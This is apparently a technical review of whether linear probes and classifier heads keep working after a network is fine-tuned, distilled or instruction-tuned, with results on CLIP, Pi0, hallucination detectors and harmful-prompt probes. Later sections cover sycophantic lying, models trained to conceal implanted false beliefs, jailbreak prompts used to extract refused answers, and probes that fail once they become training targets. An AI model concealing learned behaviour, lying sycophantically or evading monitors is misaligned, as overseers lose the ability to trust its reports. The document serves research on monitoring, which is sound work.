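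Fine-tuning doesn't always improve the features. With only five fine-tuning classes from Office-Home, nearest-mean accuracy on the absent classes fell by 2.6 points, or by 7.4 points if the five classes resembled each other. Freezing the head during fine-tuning also made the features worse, lowering the Office-Home figure from 73.7% to 69.5%. Mai and colleagues suspect that because a frozen head can't lower the absent classes' scores, training lowers them by changing the features instead.

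### Why both findings can hold

Mai and colleagues also explain their result with a two-layer linear network, and in their formula too, the change in an input's features depends on xᵢ·x, its overlap with the training examples. A sketch of a truck overlaps a lot with a sketch of a bus, so if the network learns to handle bus sketches better, the truck's features change in a similar way. This helps if the change of style affects both classes alike. In the distortion argument, the target inputs overlap little with the training data, so training barely changes their features.

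The starting heads also differ. In the absent-class experiments, the classifier starts with trained weights for every class, much as Kumar and colleagues recommend. An untrained head does the most damage.

The two papers also measure different things. Kumar and colleagues test the head produced by fine-tuning, and a poor result doesn't mean that the target features have become useless. In the numerical example, the feature for target inputs is still good, and refitting the head on target data would give the correct weight, v = 1. But the source data now require v = 0.79, so no single head suits both.

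### Tests on newer models

Some of the damage that people attribute to fine-tuning comes from the training algorithm. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) beat several methods that train only a small number of weights. When labels were scarcest, fine-tuning with Adam, a more popular algorithm, made CLIP much worse than it was before fine-tuning.

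Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. With so few images, that average is too small, so the steps are too large. In three of the experiments, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times the size of SGD's. Mrabah and colleagues then rescaled Adam's learning rate once, so that its first step matched SGD's. Adam's average accuracy over six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for SGD. In the absent-class experiments, Adam also ruined the network at some settings, but it worked about as well as SGD when the learning rate was small.

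These accuracies don't refute the distortion argument, because they are for new images from the same datasets, not from a different distribution. CLIP also gets its initial class weights from its text encoder, so there is no untrained head. Kumar and colleagues tried several learning rates in each experiment, so oversized steps are a less likely explanation of their results. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) still describes fine-tuning CLIP as commonly reducing its accuracy on other distributions.

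In language models, preserving the old representation seems to help a little. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested it on questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy was 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a penalty that kept one layer's activations close to their pretrained values raised it to between 0.244 and 0.291, depending on the layer. When the penalty instead pulled the activations towards those of a better copy of the model, pretrained from a different random seed, accuracy reached 0.403. The fine-tuned model was the worst of ten copies, so others may gain less from using another copy's features. The result fits the theorem's condition that pretrained features must be good to be worth preserving.

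Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, looked at the same condition in eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a relation the model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on the labels for some places, such as Paris, and tested whether it gave the correct labels for others, such as Munich.

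Mehri and Schütze found that the models generalised best on relations that a linear probe could decode before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and later generalisation was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. Controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text lowered it to 0.70 to 0.82. The correlation suggests that full fine-tuning often builds on the same structure that a head on the frozen network would use, but it can't establish that linear structure causes the generalisation, because they didn't manipulate the probe's accuracy.

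### Measuring how far a representation has moved

The simplest way to measure the change is to run the same input through the network before and after fine-tuning and compare the two activation vectors by distance or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity can mislead in both directions. If a coordinate with a large, nearly constant value dominates the vectors, their cosine stays close to 1 even when the other coordinates change. For example, the cosine between (100, 1) and (100, −1) is 0.9998, but a head that reads only the second coordinate changes its prediction. Conversely, rotating every vector by 90 degrees gives a cosine of 0 without destroying any information. Tsatsos found that representations do rotate in distilled language models.

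Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotations. Put the old activations for n inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the new ones in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs i and j, of (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ). CKA is therefore high if inputs that were similar before fine-tuning are still similar afterwards. It is 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

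CKA is a poor guide to whether an old head still works, because rotating the representation can ruin the head and leave CKA at 1. CKA also gives most weight to high-variance directions. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, and fine-tuning replaces the second with unrelated noise of the same variance. CKA between the old and new representations is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, but a head that used only the second feature is now no better than chance.

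A third approach compares outputs. For a language model, this is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities p after fine-tuning and q before it, averaged over many positions in a text:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

If two tokens were equally likely and retraining raises the probability of one to 55%, the divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.005. If it raises the probability to 72%, the divergence is 0.10. The divergence measures what users will notice, but misses changes to activations that later layers ignore or cancel out. Averaging it can also hide a few large changes, and the average only covers the kind of text used to compute it.

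Researchers can also fit heads for labels unrelated to the fine-tuning task, using the old activations and then the new ones. If accuracy at predicting a prompt's language drops from 99% to 70%, that information has become harder for a head to read. The test covers only the labels researchers choose, and because they fit a new head each time, it won't detect a rotation of the activations. The nearest-class-mean test on absent classes works similarly.

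Other measures cover parts of the computation. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) measures how far CLIP's attention maps move from their pretrained state. These maps show which parts of an image the network uses, but not what it computes from them.

### A robot policy that fails in altered scenes

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, used several of these measures on Pi0, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They fine-tuned it on four sets of ten simulated tasks, one task after another, and mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. They then tested it in the original scenes and in altered ones, with different lighting, camera angles, object positions or wording, among other changes. The table gives the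 success rate just after Pi0 learned each task and the average amount it lost later, where a negative loss is an improvement:

| Task set | Original scenes, at first | Lost later | Altered scenes, at first | Lost later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.036 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

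Pi0 kept almost all of its skills in the original scenes but lost most of its ability to use them in altered ones. Testing only the original scenes would not have revealed this loss.

Measured with CKA, activations in the vision encoder drifted by similar amounts for original and altered scenes. In the layers that combine vision and language, they drifted slightly more for altered scenes, and the difference was largest in the module that produces movements. This is the opposite of what the distortion argument predicts, which is more change on inputs like the training data. The stored examples may explain this, since they keep correcting the network on the original scenes but not on the altered ones. The comparison is imperfect because the recorded movements for the two kinds of scene came from different stages of training.

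Ruiz and colleagues also fitted linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's hand and the object it was handling. Probes fitted on the original scenes did badly on altered ones, often worse than always guessing the average position. Fitting new probes on the altered scenes recovered part of the lost accuracy in most cases. The network therefore still encoded much of the position information, but in a form that the original probes could not decode.

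It is less certain that this mismatch caused the robot's failures. The transferred probe did worst in 93% to 97% of all combinations of task and checkpoint, so the mismatch was probably present before most of the forgetting happened. The probes also had no penalty on their weights, and such probes can make wild predictions on unfamiliar data even if the network is fine. The experiment covers only one training run of one network, Pi0. It fully updated the vision encoder and a few other parts, and used low-rank adapters for the rest.

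### Detectors that change the network they read

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds the product of two much thinner trainable matrices, A and B, to a frozen weight matrix W. Some recent detectors train adapters together with a linear head. Removing the adapters restores the original network exactly, but while active they change the activations the head receives.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used this method to detect invented names, dates and citations in a language model's answers. Another model with web search labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not, and the detector estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented one. On long factual answers from Llama-3.1-8B, adapters raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894. On medical questions, which were not in the training data, the gain was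 also 0.04. On mathematics problems with the 70B model, the gain was only 0.011, and the share of wrong answers caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 65%.

The adapters also change what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a KL penalty to the training loss:

loss = (1 − λ) · detection loss + λ · KL divergence from the original model

| Detector on Llama-3.1-8B | KL divergence | Answers preferred to the original's | MMLU accuracy | AUROC |
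|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the detector keeps 90% of the gain in AUROC, and the model's answers are about as good as before. A weak penalty doesn't stop the detector's training from changing how the model hallucinates. In some examples with the head on the last layer and little regularisation, the model became more cautious. When asked about a referee, it still gave a wrong name but added that it couldn't confirm it.

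Papers differ on what an adapter-based score measures. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) treats the adapter as a probe that learns to measure the competence of the frozen weights. But an adapter can also learn part of the task, as a large non-linear probe can. *RAGognizer* (2026), another hallucination detector, trains its adapters and head together so that the detection signal shapes the model's representations. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) fits its probes with trained adapters in place, so it presents the results as evidence about the fine-tuned model.

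The second reading is safer. In the Llama experiment, a linear head can get an AUROC of 0.854 from the original activations, and the other 0.04 became available only after the adapters changed them. The KL penalty doesn't prevent such changes, because it constrains only the outputs. The detector's head takes its input from layer 30 of 32, where activations can still move in directions that the last two layers barely use.

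Freezing the model's weights doesn't guarantee that the classifier head receives the same activations. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trains no adapters, but it inserts a few learned vectors into the input, which change the activations the head receives. By contrast, the detector in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) changes neither the model nor its input, so its score still depends on the original activations, even if its non-linear head does more computation on them than a linear one would.

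These changes may not matter for catching invented citations. Obeso and colleagues' detectors lose only about 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when applied to text that a different model wrote, so their scores seem to depend mostly on the text and the detector's own knowledge, and only a little on the internal state of the model that produced the text. Someone who wants to keep the original model's answers unchanged can run the adapted copy separately over the finished text, which requires a second pass.

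## Does an old head still work after the network has been retrained?

An old head often still works after the network has been retrained. Probes fitted to a base model can rank harmful prompts against benign ones about as well on later versions of the model, even though the activations have changed a good deal. But the old threshold may no longer suit the new network, and performance drops more on some kinds of input than on others.

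### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos tested this on four base models, each with two successors. One is the chat model that the base model's developer made from it by instruction tuning. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the same base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

Tsatsos trained the probes on the 450 prompts in XSTest, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. The safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, so a random split would put the same words in the training and test sets. To avoid this, Tsatsos grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterparts, making eight groups. Tsatsos used seven groups to choose each probe's layer and fit its weights, and tested the probe on the eighth.

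To transfer a probe, Tsatsos applied it to the successor at the same layer, keeping its weights and the base model's means and standard deviations. A second probe, refitted to the successor's activations for the same prompts, served as the comparison. All the models in a family received identical tokens, with no chat template, so only the network differed. These are the average AUROCs over the eight test groups:

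| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | Refitted probe, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
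| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving the old probe from a base model to its successor changes its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. This comparison makes the old probe look slightly better than it should, because the successors are easier to classify than the base models. On the successors, the old probe scores 0.006 to 0.033 below a refitted one. The recovered share isn't useful here because it divides by the loss, which is close to zero.

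On OR-Bench, which none of the probes were trained on, the old probes' AUROCs change by −0.015 to +0.053. Refitting the probes on XSTest would raise AUROC on OR-Bench by about 0.06 for two of the instruction-tuned models, but lower it by 0.03 for the instruction-tuned Math model. A head refitted to the new network can therefore do worse than the old one on data from another source.

A probe that mostly detects words might still work after any retraining that leaves those words easy to identify. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier has an AUROC of 0.728, well below the probes, so vocabulary can't explain most of their success. On OR-Bench, the best text-only classifier reaches 0.640 and the Llama base probe only 0.669, so the fact that this probe still works after retraining is weak evidence that a representation of harm survived.

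The eight similar results are weaker evidence than they appear. The nominal margins of error reach ±0.042 and are too narrow because the training sets overlap, so a modest loss remains possible. Some losses are also larger than the averages show. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for each model family, the distilled Llama model lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events. All four distilled models were made with the same recipe, and all the base models belong to the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 series.

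Tsatsos also tested models trained from the same base models using only reinforcement learning. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the old probes' AUROCs changed by no more than 0.002. Because these models had barely changed, the results don't show whether a probe still works after a larger change.

### How far the directions rotate

The rotations in the table are angles between safety directions. A model's safety direction runs from its mean activation on safe prompts to its mean activation on unsafe ones. Tsatsos scaled both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing them. Distillation rotates the direction by 30.5° to 35.1°, and instruction tuning rotates it by 17.1° to 33.6°. For scale, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart.

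To test whether the safety direction had moved unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 come from the 35 possible ways to divide the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three come from simple features of the text: whether it opens with "How", whether any later word has a capital letter, and whether it is longer than the median.

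In three of the four distilled models, the safety direction rotated slightly further than all 35 group-division directions, and in the fourth it rotated slightly less. The margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated further than the safety direction in every family. Distillation seems to have rotated many directions by similar amounts, so a 35° rotation is not evidence that it changed how the models handle harmful requests in particular.

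### What a rotation costs

Suppose the safe and unsafe activations in the successor form two round clouds, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Their means are a distance D apart along the new safety direction. A refitted probe scores inputs along that direction, so its class separation is

d′ = D/σ

The old probe scores inputs along the old safety direction, which is at an angle θ to the new one. Projected onto the old direction, the distance between the means shrinks to D cos θ. The standard deviation is still σ because the clouds are round, so

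d′ = (D cos θ)/σ

Dividing the second result by the first gives the share of the separation that the old probe keeps, which is cos θ.

By this formula, even a large angle lowers AUROC only slightly. For the distilled Llama model, θ is 35.1° and cos θ is 0.82. The refitted probe's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying that by 0.82 gives 1.71, or a predicted AUROC of 0.886, and the old probe scored 0.897.

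Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

For example, suppose the class means are 2 apart in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The old probe uses only that direction, so its d′ is 2. Retraining then also moves the means 1.15 apart in a second, perpendicular direction. This rotates the vector between the means by 30°, but the old probe's d′ is still 2.

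The share of a refitted probe's d′ that the old probe keeps depends on how useful the second direction is to the refitted probe. If the standard deviation there is also 1, the refitted d′ is √(2² + 1.15²) = 2.31, and the old probe keeps 87%, which is cos 30°. If the standard deviation there is 3, the refitted d′ is 2.04 and the old probe keeps 98%. An old probe therefore keeps more than cos θ if the new movement is mostly in directions where the activations vary too much to separate the classes well. This can happen even after standardising each coordinate, because the coordinates remain correlated.

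This explanation is plausible but tentative. For three of the four distilled models, the difference from cos θ is within the margin of error. On the instruction-tuned models, the share kept ranges from 7 points below cos θ to 8 points above it. The angle also doesn't predict the change in AUROC, so it can't replace running the old probe on labelled prompts.

### Answers that chat models refuse to give

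Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, also applied probes trained on base models to the instruction-tuned versions of those models. The probes predict the number a model gives when asked, for example, about the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The labels are the model's own answers, so they needn't be true.

The researchers gave each of three base models from the Gemma 2 and Yi series a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of an occupation. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token to predict the base model's answers to questions about the occupation. The instruction-tuned versions usually refuse such questions, so the researchers used jailbreak prompts to get answers. They then measured how well the old probe's predictions correlated with those answers.

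For countries and for many attributes of occupations, the old probes did about as well as probes fitted to the instruction-tuned models. They did worse for political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases the newly fitted probes did badly too.

Failures are harder to interpret here than in the harmful-prompt test, because the labels change along with the network. An old probe may fail only because the instruction-tuned model gives different answers. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted numbers are right, because correlation ignores any constant offset or change of scale.

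### Sycophantic lies in base and chat models

Training can also change how well a probe trained on one kind of input works on another. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lying, in which a model switches its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

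The probe directions for ordinary truth and for sycophantic lying were also less similar in the chat models than in the base models. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training (instruction tuning and other training that turns a base model into a chat model) makes the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. They suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

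Every model had newly fitted probes, so this isn't a direct test of an old head. But the result suggests that a truth probe from a base model could still work on plain statements in the chat version while missing more of the sycophantic lies. A check that used only plain statements would not detect this problem.

The finding is less certain for the two Qwen2.5 models, where the difference appears only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. The probes weren't very good at detecting sycophantic lies in the base models either, so anyone who wants to detect such lies should include examples of them in the training data.

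### Models trained on false documents

Sometimes the new training is meant to change what a probe measures. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented articles and reports so that it treats their contents as true. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that the models also started treating unrelated fictional and made-up companies, people and places as real.

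The study compared two training methods. Direct training trains the chat model itself, while grafting trains the base model and then adds the resulting change in weights to the chat model. A second stage of training then taught both kinds of model to conceal the behaviour they had learned from the documents.

The probes learned from 1,600 true and false statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts, using activations from the unmodified chat model. With one of these four subjects left out of training, they had an average AUROC of 0.947 on Qwen3-14B and 0.966 on Llama-3.3-70B. Nutter and colleagues then froze them and tested how well they separated statements about real entities from statements about fictional ones:

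| Network | Unmodified | Direct training | Grafting | Direct, after concealment | Grafting, after concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The same kind of training lowered the old probes' AUROC by 0.19 on one network and 0.02 on the other. On Qwen, the second stage of training recovered 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC without any change to the probes. Drift doesn't steadily increase with training, so a probe's result on an early checkpoint, good or bad, may not hold on later ones.

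The fall on Qwen could mean that the old probes no longer match the activations, or that the network itself now distinguishes less clearly between real and fictional things. Qwen's answers suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the fall. Before training, the average probability it gave that an entity was real was 87 points higher for real entities than for made-up ones. The gap was 31 points after direct training and 70 after grafting. Refitting the probes on the trained models would help to separate the two explanations. If the new probes did no better than the old ones, the distinction itself has probably become harder to read.

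On Llama, the average gap between the probabilities the old probes gave to real and made-up entities shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 points after direct training, while AUROC fell by only 0.02. The two measures may not cover exactly the same entities, but this is what we would expect if training had moved the scores closer together without changing their order much.

### A failed probe without any retraining

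An old probe can fail even if the network's weights haven't changed. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) froze a small Gemma 2 model and changed only its prompt. The model labelled online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or attacking someone's identity. They adapted a plain instruction in three ways: searching for better wording, adding learned vectors to the input, and adding learned vectors to the attention computation at every layer.

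Probes fitted with the plain instruction had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.83 when the prompt stayed the same, but between 0.16 and 0.73 with the adapted prompts. F1 combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over comments. A probe that never predicted a label would score about 0.33, because about a third of the comments have no labels. Refitting the probes for each adapted prompt raised their scores to between 0.74 and 0.80.

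The failure of an old probe on adapted prompts doesn't prove that the prompts made the model do the task in a new way. Padding of the same length with no useful content also degraded the old probes, and it lowered the model's own score on the task. The padding moved the activations less than any of the three adaptations did.

Some of the loss may come from a misplaced threshold. In an early layer, 95% to 98% of the squared movement in the activations was the same for every comment, both with padding and with the adapted prompts. This shared movement shifts every score equally, so moving the threshold can undo its effect. In a later layer, only 48% to 68% was shared, so a new threshold could probably recover less of the loss.

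The same problem can arise with a successor, since a chat model often comes with a template or system prompt that the base model didn't have. One control is to run the old network with the new template, or with neutral text of the same length, and apply the old head. If the head fails there too, the change of context could explain the failure on the successor. A second control is to run the successor on prompts in the old format. Tsatsos held the prompts constant, which isolates the effect of retraining but doesn't show how well the probes work in the chat format people use.

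These comparisons separate the effects of context and weights, but they don't show that the content of the training mattered. Testing that requires a training equivalent of the padding control, such as a copy of the old network trained for the same number of steps on unrelated text. If the old head does as badly on that copy as on the successor, its failure isn't specific to what the successor learned.

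### Keeping, recalibrating or refitting the head

The original labelled prompts are the best place to start. Labels that describe the prompts, such as whether a request is harmful, still apply after the network changes, but labels for something the model does, such as whether its answer was correct, have to be collected again for the retrained network. Probing the same layer as before is reasonable for a first test, because the best layer for truth probes was the same in the base and chat versions of every model pair that Ying and colleagues examined.

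The test should compare the old head with a refitted one on examples that neither head trained on. It needs enough examples to detect a small gain, since refitting may not improve the results by much. With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, an AUROC of 0.90 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.04, which is larger than any gain from refitting in the XSTest table. Scoring both heads on the same prompts reduces the margin of error for the difference between them.

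It makes sense to keep the old head if it ranks examples about as well as the refitted one and its error rates at the existing threshold are still acceptable. Error rates can change even when ranking barely does. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's alarming but benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although AUROC changed by at most 0.042.

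A head like that needs recalibrating. Part of this can be done without labels, by running the same prompts through both networks, measuring the average change in score, and moving the threshold by that amount. This is enough only if benign and harmful scores have shifted by the same amount. If they haven't, or if the traffic has also changed, the new threshold has to be set using labeled examples from current traffic.

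Refitting is worthwhile when the new head ranks examples clearly better. It is also safer if the successor's training used the old head's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a fixed probe can become unreliable when its own score is a training target, even if a freshly trained probe can still detect the property. When the labelled prompts are still available, refitting takes little enough work to try for every successor. Before the new head replaces the old one, it still needs to be tested on data from another source, and on each important kind of input separately, because a good average can hide a loss like the one on historical events.
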